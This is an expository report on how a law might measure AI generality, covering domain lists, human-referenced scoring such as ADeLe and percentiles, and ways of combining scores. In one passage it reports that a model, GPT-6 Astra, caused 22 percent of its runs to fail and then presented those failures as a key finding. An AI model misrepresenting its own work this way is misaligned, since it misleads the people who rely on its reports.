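One advantage of using an established taxonomy of human abilities, such as Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC), is that nobody designed it to favour a particular model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a list fixed in advance prevents a developer from seeing the results first and then choosing the subset on which its model did best. But the paper distinguishes CHC's independent origin from the choices people later made for AI, including how to adapt the tests and how much weight to give each ability.

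CHC does not supply a single list either. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* cites a version with sixteen broad abilities, including smell and touch, and then reduces the ten Hendrycks abilities to two dimensions. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) uses CHC for a generality score but omits memory and speed, which it covers under a different heading. Google DeepMind has its own list of ten faculties. Like the Hendrycks list, the version of CHC that Burden and colleagues describe has ten broad abilities, but it combines storage and retrieval into one ability and splits speed into processing speed and reaction speed. If the tests of searching, comparing, reading, writing and arithmetic count as processing speed and the other five as reaction speed, GPT-5 scores 58 percent on this list. The two changes cancel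 almost exactly in the average, but GPT-5 gets at least half the points in six domains instead of five.

Human categories may also not suit machines. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) warn against the "ascription fallacy", which is concluding that a machine works like a human mind because it performs at a human level. Their main example is Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on more than ten million human choices from psychology experiments. On one standard task, language models without that training matched human behaviour about as well once they were given a description of the task. A good match with human choices is therefore weak evidence of a human-like mechanism.

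A regulator can often ignore mechanisms and consider only whether the model does the task. But the evaluator can test only a few tasks from each domain and has to assume that the model would do similarly on the rest. For the CHC abilities, a century of data supports that assumption in people, but it is less secure in language models. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) cites research that ranked language models by their scores on psychological tests designed for people. The ranking did not match the models' behaviour on related practical tasks, and for sexism and racism the two ran in opposite directions. Those tests measure attitudes, not abilities, so the result does not refute the Hendrycks categories, but it does mean that someone should check each category on AI models before a law relies on it.

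An evaluator could make that check and then merge any domains in which models' scores rise and fall together. If every model that is good at algebra is equally good at geometry, the two hardly need to be listed separately. But the pattern depends on which models are in the sample. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* reports that, on a set of four benchmarks, a single dimension accounted for 92 percent of the variation in scores among models from 2023 and 2024, about fifteen times as much as the next dimension. After the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, its share fell to 64 percent, only 1.8 times that of the next. An evaluator following the merging rule would have found roughly one domain in 2024 and two afterwards, so an old model's count could have changed because other companies had released new models. Someone would also have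 to choose how closely scores must move together before domains merge. If all models' scores moved together perfectly, only one domain would remain, and a chess engine and a chatbot could each be said to cover either all of it or none.

A legislature could instead write the list of domains into law. Every evaluator would then count in the same way, and developers would know in advance which domains matter. Legislators would still have to choose the boundaries, and companies would lobby over them. A company whose model cannot process sound would want hearing listed as a separate domain if it wanted the model classed as narrow, but left off the list if it wanted to advertise the model as general. The purpose of the law can narrow the options. Occupations suit a law about replacing workers, while abilities such as planning are more relevant to a law about systems that act without supervision.

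Almost any sensible list of domains gives the same result for extreme cases. A chess engine would pass at most one or two domains on any of the lists above, and a frontier language model would pass many. The choice of list decides the result for a coding model, because a list of subjects puts all its work under coding, while the Standard Occupational Classification divides the same work among web developers, database administrators, information security analysts and others.

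## Setting the standard of competence against people

After choosing the domains, an evaluator has to set a standard of competence for each, which is the level a model must reach for that domain to count. The EU's AI Act requires a general-purpose model to perform tasks "competently" but does not specify a level. A common proposal is to report a human-referenced score, which compares a model's performance with that of a defined group of people.

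### Why an average is not enough

A percentage of right answers means little unless the reader knows how hard the questions were. Burden and colleagues point out that guessing alone can earn 45 percent on one benchmark and 33 percent on another. They also object to comparing a model with the average human score, because an average hides how widely people differ.

Suppose people average 50 percent on both a vocabulary test and a logic test. Everyone scores between 48 and 52 percent on the vocabulary test, while scores on the logic test are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. A model that gets 45 percent on both tests reaches 90 percent of the human average on each, but it does worse than everyone on the vocabulary test and better than 45 percent of people on the logic test.

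A few exceptional people can also distort a mean. If nine people score 20 percent and one scores 100, the mean is 28 percent, and a model that scores 25 percent is below average even though it outscored nine of the ten people.

To avoid these problems, an evaluator needs each person's results, preferably on each question. Burden and colleagues warn that the papers behind existing benchmarks often lack such results, and that the groups of people tested range from experts to non-experts.

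### The ADeLe procedure

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents a three-step procedure called Annotated Demand Levels (ADeLe), which measures a model by the difficulty of the questions it can answer. Burden and colleagues, who all helped to develop ADeLe, recommend it for applying the AI Act.

1. Rate the questions. Written rubrics describe 18 kinds of demand, each on a scale from 0 (absent) to 5 or more. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved in her absence might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applies the rubrics, and human reviewers have checked its ratings. The collection has 16,108 questions from public benchmarks, which makes 289,944 ratings.

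2. Plot success against demand. To measure logical reasoning at level 3, the evaluator takes the questions that rate 3 for logical reasoning, discards any that rate above 3 for something else, and works out the model's average score on the rest. The discarding matters because a model might fail a moderate logic question only because it also requires advanced chemistry.

3. Read off the level at which the model succeeds half the time. That level is its ability score for the domain.

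If a model's success rates at levels 1 to 5 were 96, 90, 74, 42 and 18 percent, the curve would cross 50 percent between levels 3 and 4. A straight line between those two points gives an ability of 3 + (74 − 50) ÷ (74 − 42) = 3.75.

Eleven of the 18 demands are mental abilities and five are branches of knowledge. The other two are how unusual a question is and how much material it contains. Unusualness matters because a model may have memorised a common question. The amount of material matters because a model that gets each easy addition right 95 percent of the time gets ten of them all right only 60 percent of the time, even though ten need no more mathematical ability than one. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

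The ratings also help predict results on new questions. If a model's abilities in four domains are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question requires 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is too low. Burden and colleagues report that a program trained on such ratings to predict results routinely scored 0.85 or higher on a standard measure of accuracy. Given one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, a program with that score gives the first a higher chance of success at least 85 percent of the time. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the same ratings to estimate the risk of failure before a model answers.

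The main advantage for a regulator is that a model's score does not depend on which other models exist or on a fixed set of questions. An evaluator can replace a benchmark that has become too easy and keep the same scale.

But the 50 percent rule, a convention from psychological testing, is lenient. The model with an ability of 3.75 still fails about a quarter of the questions at level 3. The levels also come from the wording of the rubrics, so the score alone does not show how many people could do as well.

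### Tying the levels to people

Burden and colleagues propose to supply that missing comparison by human norming, which means recalibrating the scale with human results. If p is the share of people who can answer a question, its level l would satisfy:

p = 10^(−l)

| Level | Share of people who succeed | People to test for one expected success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 in 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 10 |
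| 2 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 |

The lower levels are affordable to measure. Burden and colleagues think a few hundred questions per domain would be enough, with dozens of people answering each one on an online platform such as Prolific. If fifty people answer one question at level 2, usually none of them will get it right, but if they each answer a hundred such questions, they should give about fifty right answers in total.

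Level 5 would naively take some 100,000 people, and even that many would have a 37 percent chance of producing no right answer at all. An evaluator who wanted a 95 percent chance of at least one would need about 300,000. Burden and colleagues consider this infeasible and propose three ways round it:

- Test people on questions of moderate difficulty, fit a curve to their success rates, and extend it to the harder levels.
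- Have a language model pick out the questions that look extremely hard, and give only those to human experts.
- Recruit people who are likely to succeed. This biases the sample, but it can at least confirm that somebody can answer the question.

Extending a curve magnifies small measurement errors. With success rates of 10 percent at level 1 and 1 percent at level 2, a straight line on a logarithmic scale gives the correct figure of 1 in 100,000 at level 5. If the evaluator had measured 1.3 percent at level 2 instead, the line would give 1 in 35,000.

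A legal standard may not need the upper levels, because matching the median person takes a level of only about 0.3. But Burden and colleagues suggest 4.0 on the original scale as a cutoff that fits regulators' expectations of competence. If norming confirmed the proposed formula, a model at 4.0 could do what only one person in 10,000 can do, which is far beyond ordinary competence. They also give "a human-normed score of 50%" as an example threshold. Until someone collects the human data, a legislature can't know how demanding a cutoff of 4.0 would be.

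### Google DeepMind's percentile profiles

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, uses a simpler comparison, ranking an AI system among people who took the same tests. It divides intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions (such as planning and resisting an impulse). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones.

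The evaluation has three stages:

1. Give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be held out, meaning that they are private and nobody could have trained the system on the answers. They should vary in difficulty and format, and an independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results.

2. Give the same tasks to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States. They should have the same instructions, answer format and tools as the system.

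3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms. A system that beats 620 out of 1,000 people at reasoning and 310 at attention is at the 62nd percentile for one and the 31st for the other.

Burnell and colleagues expect a system below the human median in any of the ten faculties to struggle with at least some real-world work, and a system above the median in all ten to do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, but the researchers would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions. They set no legal cutoff, and the profiles they show are of hypothetical systems.

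Measuring a percentile near the median takes fairly few people. With 400, random sampling error is about five percentage points either way. At the 99th percentile, only about four of the 400 would outscore the system, so a few unusual participants could change the result.

A law that required a model to beat the median in all ten faculties would also hold it to a standard that most adults fail. If people's scores in the ten were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the actual share would be larger. It would be one in eleven if scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5.

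Many of the tests needed to compare models with people don't exist yet. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the tests for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition, and many of the good tests for other faculties are public, so developers may have trained models on them. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of those four faculties and of executive functions.

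Burnell and colleagues want to evaluate the whole system, including any built-in tools, because they expect that isolating the model will become impractical. Laws such as the AI Act classify models, so a regulator using this framework would have to decide which tools a model may have. Giving a model a search engine, for example, would turn a test of historical knowledge into a test of searching.

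Google DeepMind had used percentiles before. Its *Levels of AGI* framework, which Morris and colleagues presented in 2023, had these bands:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
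| Superhuman | Better than all people |

"Skilled" meant having the relevant skill, so the comparison group for English writing was adults literate and fluent in English. For specialised work, the median of such a group is a higher standard than the median of the 2026 sample, which includes people who have never done the work.

### Which people

The formula for human norming shows how much the choice of people matters. Take a medical question that one adult in 1,000 can answer, along with one biology graduate in 20 and half of practising doctors. These figures are invented, but the pattern is realistic. A model that gets such questions right half the time would have three different ability scores:

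| Comparison group | Share who succeed | Model's ability score | Passes a standard of level 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 1 in 1,000 | 3.0 | Yes |
| Biology graduates | 1 in 20 | 1.3 | Yes |
| Practising doctors | 1 in 2 | 0.3 | No |

Burden and colleagues suggest matching the comparison group to the domain, with highly educated people for scientific reasoning and a broad sample for general language comprehension. That makes each comparison more informative, but passing in science would be much harder than passing in language, and a law that counts passes would treat the two as equal. Burden and colleagues also recommend screening participants by education and giving different groups some of the same questions, so that evaluators can convert scores between the groups' scales.

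Published standards range widely. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with a well-educated adult. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asks whether an AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, and concludes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" meets that standard.

An employer's standard can be even stricter. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results.

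*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round and defines a score as the share of a checklist that the model's work satisfies. Only 100 percent means that Epoch could hand the task over. The best models in that round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work they produced. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

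Epoch's results are good evidence that high benchmark scores do not amount to professional competence, at least in one workplace. They are weaker evidence about how many tasks models can do, because Epoch drops tasks that models have mastered. Before publishing the October results, it removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably in one try. That round had 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so removing one matters. With the chart task included, Fable 5.1 would have had a pass.

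### Getting it right every time

People rarely call someone competent at a simple task they often get wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that are elementary for people, such as identifying colours, measures this reliability. A model must answer correctly every time the benchmark repeats a question and, under a stricter rule, must also answer close variants correctly. Models from several companies fail some of these tasks.

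Rare errors add up quickly under such rules. A model with a 97 percent chance of answering each question correctly on each independent try gets five tries in a row right 86 percent of the time. If it instead always failed the same 3 percent of questions and never the others, its five-try score would still be 97 percent. Comparing single-try and repeated scores therefore helps show whether a model lacks an ability or only uses it unreliably, one of the questions behind *Humanity's First Exam*.

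ADeLe's 50 percent rule would credit a model with a difficulty level at which it succeeds only half the time. That may be fair for hard research problems, where one correct proof is valuable even after several failed attempts, but it is too lenient for reading a dosage off a label. A regulator could keep the ADeLe curve and read it at 90 or 95 percent instead. In the earlier example, the model succeeded 90 percent of the time at level 2, so a 90 percent rule would lower its ability score from 3.75 to 2.

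*Humanity's First Exam* covers only elementary tasks, so it can show that a model is unreliable but not how far the model's competence extends. A legal test would need questions that represent the whole domain.

### How well a human standard works

The main argument for a human standard is that it is stable and meaningful. Adults' abilities change slowly, so "better than half of adults at reasoning" should mean much the same in 2030 as it does now, whereas a standard set against other models changes whenever a company releases a better model. Legislators and judges can also understand a comparison with people without knowing about benchmarks.

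Setting the standard against people is expensive because every new set of questions needs a new group of people to answer it without help. Participants who secretly used a chatbot would raise the human baseline and make the models look worse.

The choice of population is a more serious difficulty, because it can turn a test of generality into one of capability. If the standard for legal work rises from the median adult to the practising lawyer, a model may no longer count as competent in that domain, even though it can still do all the same kinds of legal task. An expert standard would separate frontier models from weaker chatbots, but mainly by how well they perform tasks. A standard near the median adult is closer to the AI Act's criterion of a wide range of tasks and is cheaper to measure, but capable language models will probably pass it in most domains that involve only text.

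Uneven profiles complicate even that modest standard. AI systems can have abilities that people lack, such as mapping their surroundings with lasers, and Burnell and colleagues' list does not yet cover these. Zhou and colleagues consider some human categories, including working memory and processing speed, not very informative about AI. A model can also far outperform experts in one domain and do worse than an ordinary adult in another. Fable 5.2, for example, might outperform nearly everyone in the Google DeepMind sample at mathematics and still fall below the median at some visual tasks that a child finds easy. If a rule required at least median performance in every faculty, that one weakness would put one of the strongest models in the world in the same legal category as a chess engine.

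## Combining domain scores into one measure of breadth

Testing a model in several domains produces a list of scores, but a legal threshold requires a single answer. To get one, the evaluator has to choose a rule for combining the scores and a weight for each domain. These choices determine how much a low score in one domain can affect the model's legal category.

### Means and pass counts

Call a model's scores in n domains s₁, s₂, …, sₙ. Four rules are in common use:

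- The arithmetic mean is (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) ÷ n.
- The geometric mean is (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n).
- The harmonic mean is n ÷ (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₙ), and counts as zero if any score is zero.
- Under a pass count, a model is general if at least k of its n scores reach the standard of competence.

The table applies them to four invented models, each with four scores out of ten. The standard of competence is 5.

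| Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Domains passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4 |
| 10, 9, 4, 1 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 10, 10, 10, 0 | 7.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 4.9, 4.9, 4.9, 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 0 |

The arithmetic mean gives a point the same weight in every domain, so excellent scores in three domains can hide complete failure in the fourth. Halving any score lowers the geometric mean by the same proportion, whether the score was 2 or 10. The harmonic mean depends mostly on the lowest scores. A pass count allows total failure in n − k domains but gives no credit for near misses, so the last model does not pass in any domain.

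Burden and colleagues suggest the geometric or harmonic mean for an authority that wants to be cautious about classing models as general. If the authority instead counts the domains a model passes, one option they give is to require three out of four, because even the best models have an occasional blind spot.

The geometric and harmonic means are also the easiest to game if the law imposes duties on general models. Suppose a model scores 9 in all four domains, and its developer trains it to score only 0.1 in one of them. The arithmetic mean falls only to 6.8, but the geometric mean falls to 2.9 and the harmonic mean to 0.4. If a model instead counted as general when it passed three of the four domains, the developer would have to make it fail in two domains to avoid the duties. If two passes were enough, the developer would have to make it fail in three.

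### Fifteen models and three cutoffs

Burden and colleagues tried the rules on fifteen language models. Each score is a model's average ADeLe level over the four domains the researchers chose for the AI Act. An ADeLe level is the difficulty at which a model succeeds half the time. The R1-Distill models are small Qwen models that DeepSeek trained to imitate its larger reasoning model R1.

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Highest cutoff passed (3.5, 4.0 or 4.5) |
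|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 | 4.5 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.40 | 4.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 4.40 | 4.37 | 4.34 | 4.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 | 3.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 3.68 | 3.66 | 3.64 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 3.63 | 3.60 | 3.58 | 3.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 2.85 | 2.83 | 2.81 | None |
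| Llama 3.2 11B | 2.63 | 2.61 | 2.60 | None |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.35 | 2.33 | 2.32 | None |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.26 | None |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.61 | 1.59 | 1.56 | None |
| Davinci-002 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.77 | None |
| Babbage-002 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.43 | None |

Eight models pass at a cutoff of 3.5, four at 4.0 and one at 4.5, whichever mean the evaluator uses. The choice of mean changes a model's result only if the cutoff falls in the narrow gap between that model's means. At 3.6, for example, Llama 3.2 90B passes by the arithmetic mean and fails by the harmonic mean.

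The means agree closely because each model scores about equally well in all four domains. When scores vary little, the arithmetic mean exceeds the harmonic mean by roughly the variance of the scores divided by their mean. GPT-4o's gap is 0.06, so its scores typically differ from their average by only about half a level. Burden and colleagues conclude that the simple arithmetic mean is usually adequate and that the choice of cutoff matters far more than the choice of mean.

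Pass counts were less stable. Changing the required number of passes by one changed the category of many models. The experiment also counted the two parts of comprehension and the two parts of reasoning separately, for six scores in total, so those two domains had twice the influence of the others.

A cutoff of 4.0 produces odd classifications. Burden and colleagues say it admits models that people intuitively regard as general, and they name GPT-4o as an example, but GPT-4o scores 3.90 in their own table. A distilled model with 14 billion parameters passes, while GPT-4o and the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 fail.

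The result for Llama also conflicts with the EU's compute rule. Meta reported training the model on more than 15 trillion tokens. By the approximation C ≈ 6PD, training required at least 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is about 360 times the European Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model and more than three times the 10^25 FLOP threshold for the AI Act's presumption of systemic risk. Only a general-purpose model can be in the systemic-risk tier, so a cutoff of 4.0 would exclude Llama from both categories.

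The mean of four ADeLe levels measures average capability, so a model that reasons well will score higher than one that does the same kinds of task less well. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which ran the free version of ChatGPT in 2023, fails at all three cutoffs, although people used it for tasks as varied as writing recipes and computer code.

Burden and colleagues exclude chess engines and similar programs much more simply. Before scoring, they leave out every model that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks, whether as text, speech or a few worked examples.

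The newest of the fifteen models date from around the start of 2025, and today's frontier models would very probably meet all three cutoffs. Burden and colleagues designed their approach to stay relevant for about two years and want regulators to recalibrate any cutoff periodically.

### What a single zero does

The choice of mean matters much more when a model's profile is uneven. GPT-5's ten scores on the Hendrycks list average 57 percent, but its zero for long-term memory storage makes both the geometric and the harmonic mean zero, the same result as for a system that scores zero in all ten domains.

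*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* proposes a compromise between the lenient and strict means. It uses the generalised mean, a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. As p approaches 0 the formula approaches the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest single score. The lower the exponent, the less a strong domain can make up for a weak one. The coherence measure is the average of M_p over all exponents from −1 to 1:

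Coherence = ½ ∫ M_p dp, with p running from −1 to 1

| Exponent p | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic) | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric) | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic) | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence measure | 7% | 24% |

The 58 percent comes from the first version of the Hendrycks scores. Five points are enough to check the result for GPT-5. With the two end points counted at half weight, the average is (29 + 50 + 16 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 23.75 percent.

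GPT-5's geometric mean is 16 percent in this table instead of zero because the calculation replaces every zero with a floor of 0.000001. The paper introduces the floor for numerical stability, but its size greatly affects the result. If the floor were 1 percent, which is equally defensible as a minimum detectable ability, GPT-5's coherence score would be about 36 percent.

The measure is also very sensitive to improvements in the worst domain. The paper simulates a model identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30 percent for memory storage. The arithmetic mean rises by three points, but the coherence score more than doubles, to about 54 percent.

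Strict means also depend heavily on how domains are divided. Merging memory storage and retrieval adds only four points to GPT-5's arithmetic mean but raises its geometric mean from zero to 54 percent. Splitting domains has the opposite effect, because almost any model scores zero on some part if the division is fine enough. When *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* applies the geometric mean to the parts within each domain, GPT-5's score for auditory processing falls from 60 percent to nearly zero because it scores zero on rhythm and musical judgment.

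The paper defends the measure by comparing it with results on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of the ARC visual puzzles, where two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10 and 18 percent. GPT-5's 24 percent on the measure is closer to those results than 58 percent is. This is weak evidence, since the measure and the puzzle scores use unrelated scales. The measure suits its original purpose of stopping companies from calling a model with uneven abilities generally intelligent. A regulator has the opposite worry, that a powerful model will escape the law because it is weak in one domain.

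### Choosing the weights

All these rules can give some domains more weight than others. For the arithmetic mean, the evaluator chooses weights that sum to 1, multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018) point out in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* that this assumes the scores are commensurate, so that 0.7 in one domain means as much as 0.7 in another.

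If all domains have equal weight, whoever drew up the list of domains has in effect decided how much each kind of task counts, so equal weights are less neutral than they look. An evaluator could instead weight domains by economic value, such as the total wages of the people who work in them, or by the harm that a competent model could help someone do. An evaluator could also derive weights statistically from many models' scores. The figures below are invented.

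| Domain | Model's score | Equal weight | Weight by wages | Weight by risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Bookkeeping | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Biology | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Computer security | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Weighted mean | | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.31 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the model is general under the first two schemes and narrow under the third. Weighting by risk also changes what the score measures. A program that was perfect at biology and useless at everything else would score 0.45, well above this broader model's score.

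### Weighting by simplicity

The best-known attempt to avoid choosing a list of domains is Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). It defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and it counts every environment that a computer could simulate. An environment here is anything that receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, such as a game of chess or a bet on a coin toss. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more:

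Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward, at most 1, that agent π can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a complexity of 30 bits has a weight of about one billionth.

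Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter want to reward agents that expect simple patterns. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

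The measure separates narrow programs from broad ones. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, gets a very low score because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A very basic learner scores higher. It keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, repeats that action 90 percent of the time and acts at random otherwise, so it earns some reward in a great many simple environments.

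No regulator could use the formula as it stands, because no program can compute K for every environment. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), the score also depends almost entirely on environments that can be described in 100 bits or less, even though nearly all environments are more complex than that. A law about machines that replace workers or help make weapons concerns much more complicated tasks.

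The formula also doesn't remove the choice of weights. The length of the shortest program depends on the reference machine that runs it, much as it depends on the programming language. Changing the machine alters every length by at most a fixed number of bits, but a difference of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of a million. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) constructed a machine that gives 99.9 percent of the weight to one environment, in which the agent's first action leads either to full reward forever or to none. Every agent then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on that action. With a suitable machine, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter regard such machines as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one.

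### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems show that if every possible problem is equally likely, all learning and search algorithms perform equally well on average (Wolpert, 2020, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*). This is why no formula can combine domain scores without someone deciding how much each domain counts.

For example, an unknown rule assigns "yes" or "no" to four objects. A program sees two of the answers and has to guess the other two, which could be any of four pairs. Whatever it guesses, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases and neither right in one. Across the four cases it averages one right out of two, and so does a program that deliberately guesses against the pattern.

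Scientists often choose between methods by testing them on data they have set aside and keeping the one that does best. Wolpert shows that keeping the one that does worst works just as well on average across all possible problems. An algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the problems it is used on. A measure of breadth that gave every possible problem equal weight therefore could not distinguish a broad learner from a narrow one.

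The no free lunch theorems may not apply to real problems, because they require an extreme lack of structure. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that their practical relevance depends on how real-world problems are distributed, and Wolpert does not claim that all problems are equally likely. But knowing that the distribution is uneven does not help until someone specifies which problems are more common. Wolpert thinks answering "the simpler ones" just assumes one particular distribution. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) accepts that a reference must be chosen and recommends human tasks, arguing that a measure of intelligence can be valid only relative to human values.

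In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) formally treats a claim that a system is general as undefined until it specifies a family of tasks, the probability of each, a measure of performance and a budget of resources such as computing time. Majumdar also proves that arbitrarily small changes in the probabilities can change whether a system counts as general. For example, a model averaging 0.601 passes a cutoff of 0.6, but moving 0.2 percent of the weight to tasks it always fails lowers its average to 0.5998.

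If a legal cutoff applies to an average of scores that run from 0 to 1, moving 0.2 percent of the weight can change that average by at most 0.002. Only models within 0.002 of the cutoff could cross it as a result.

### Generality as evenness

Another response to the theorems is to consider how difficult the tasks are before counting how many kinds there are. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo compare two calculators. One can multiply only even numbers, and nobody would call it general. The other can multiply any numbers that fit on its display. People still consider it general for multiplication because it fails on longer numbers only for lack of capacity, not because there is a kind of multiplication it can't handle.

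Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, turn this idea into a formula. Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks of difficulty h at which a system succeeds. Then:

- Capability is the area under the curve: Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh.
- Spread is S = √(2 ∫ h ψ(h) dh − Ψ²).
- Generality is Γ = 1 ÷ S.

If a system succeeds at every task up to some difficulty and at none beyond it, the spread is zero and generality is infinite. If it succeeds at only some tasks of the same difficulty, the spread grows, and there may be a kind of task it cannot do.

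Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. A simple assistant does everything up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder. Its capability is 2, its spread is 0, and its generality is infinite. A stronger system succeeds at 90 percent of tasks at every difficulty. Its capability is 9, its spread is 10 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 3, and its generality is one third. The weaker system scores as fully general because the formula doesn't factor in the difficulty at which its abilities stop.

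In most of the experiments, generality and capability varied separately. Among 496 people who solved mazes, the correlation between the two was 0.03. On puzzles that asked for missing letters in a series, two programs built around arithmetic progressions solved some very hard items but were less general than most people, because they failed on easy series with a different pattern. High generality also makes inspection easier. A fully general system that can do one task can do every easier one, so an inspector would need only a few tests near its limit.

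The measure needs a pool of tasks and a scale of difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species. On a version of the measure that runs from −1 to 1, these programs averaged 0.75 with one difficulty scale and 0.84 with another, while 48 people who did letter puzzles averaged 0.45. The programs are general only within flower sorting, so a regulator would have to draw tasks from many domains and rate their difficulty on a common scale.

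A law that used generality in this sense alone would regulate the simple assistant and could exempt a frontier model that proves theorems but sometimes miscounts the objects in a picture. It would also give developers a reason to make their models fail easy tasks. A legislature could require a minimum capability as well, but the law would then distinguish a phone chatbot from a frontier model mostly by that minimum.

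## Testing for a general factor across models

Factor analysis and related methods use the test scores themselves to calculate the weights for combining them, so nobody has to choose the weights directly. Researchers collect many models' results on many tests and look for a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores. If the models that do well at history also tend to do well at arithmetic and programming, one number per model can summarise most of the results.

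### From a table of scores to a component

The calculation starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. Because tests differ in difficulty, researchers first standardise each column by subtracting the test's average score and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. A model with a standardised score of 1 is one standard deviation above that test's average.

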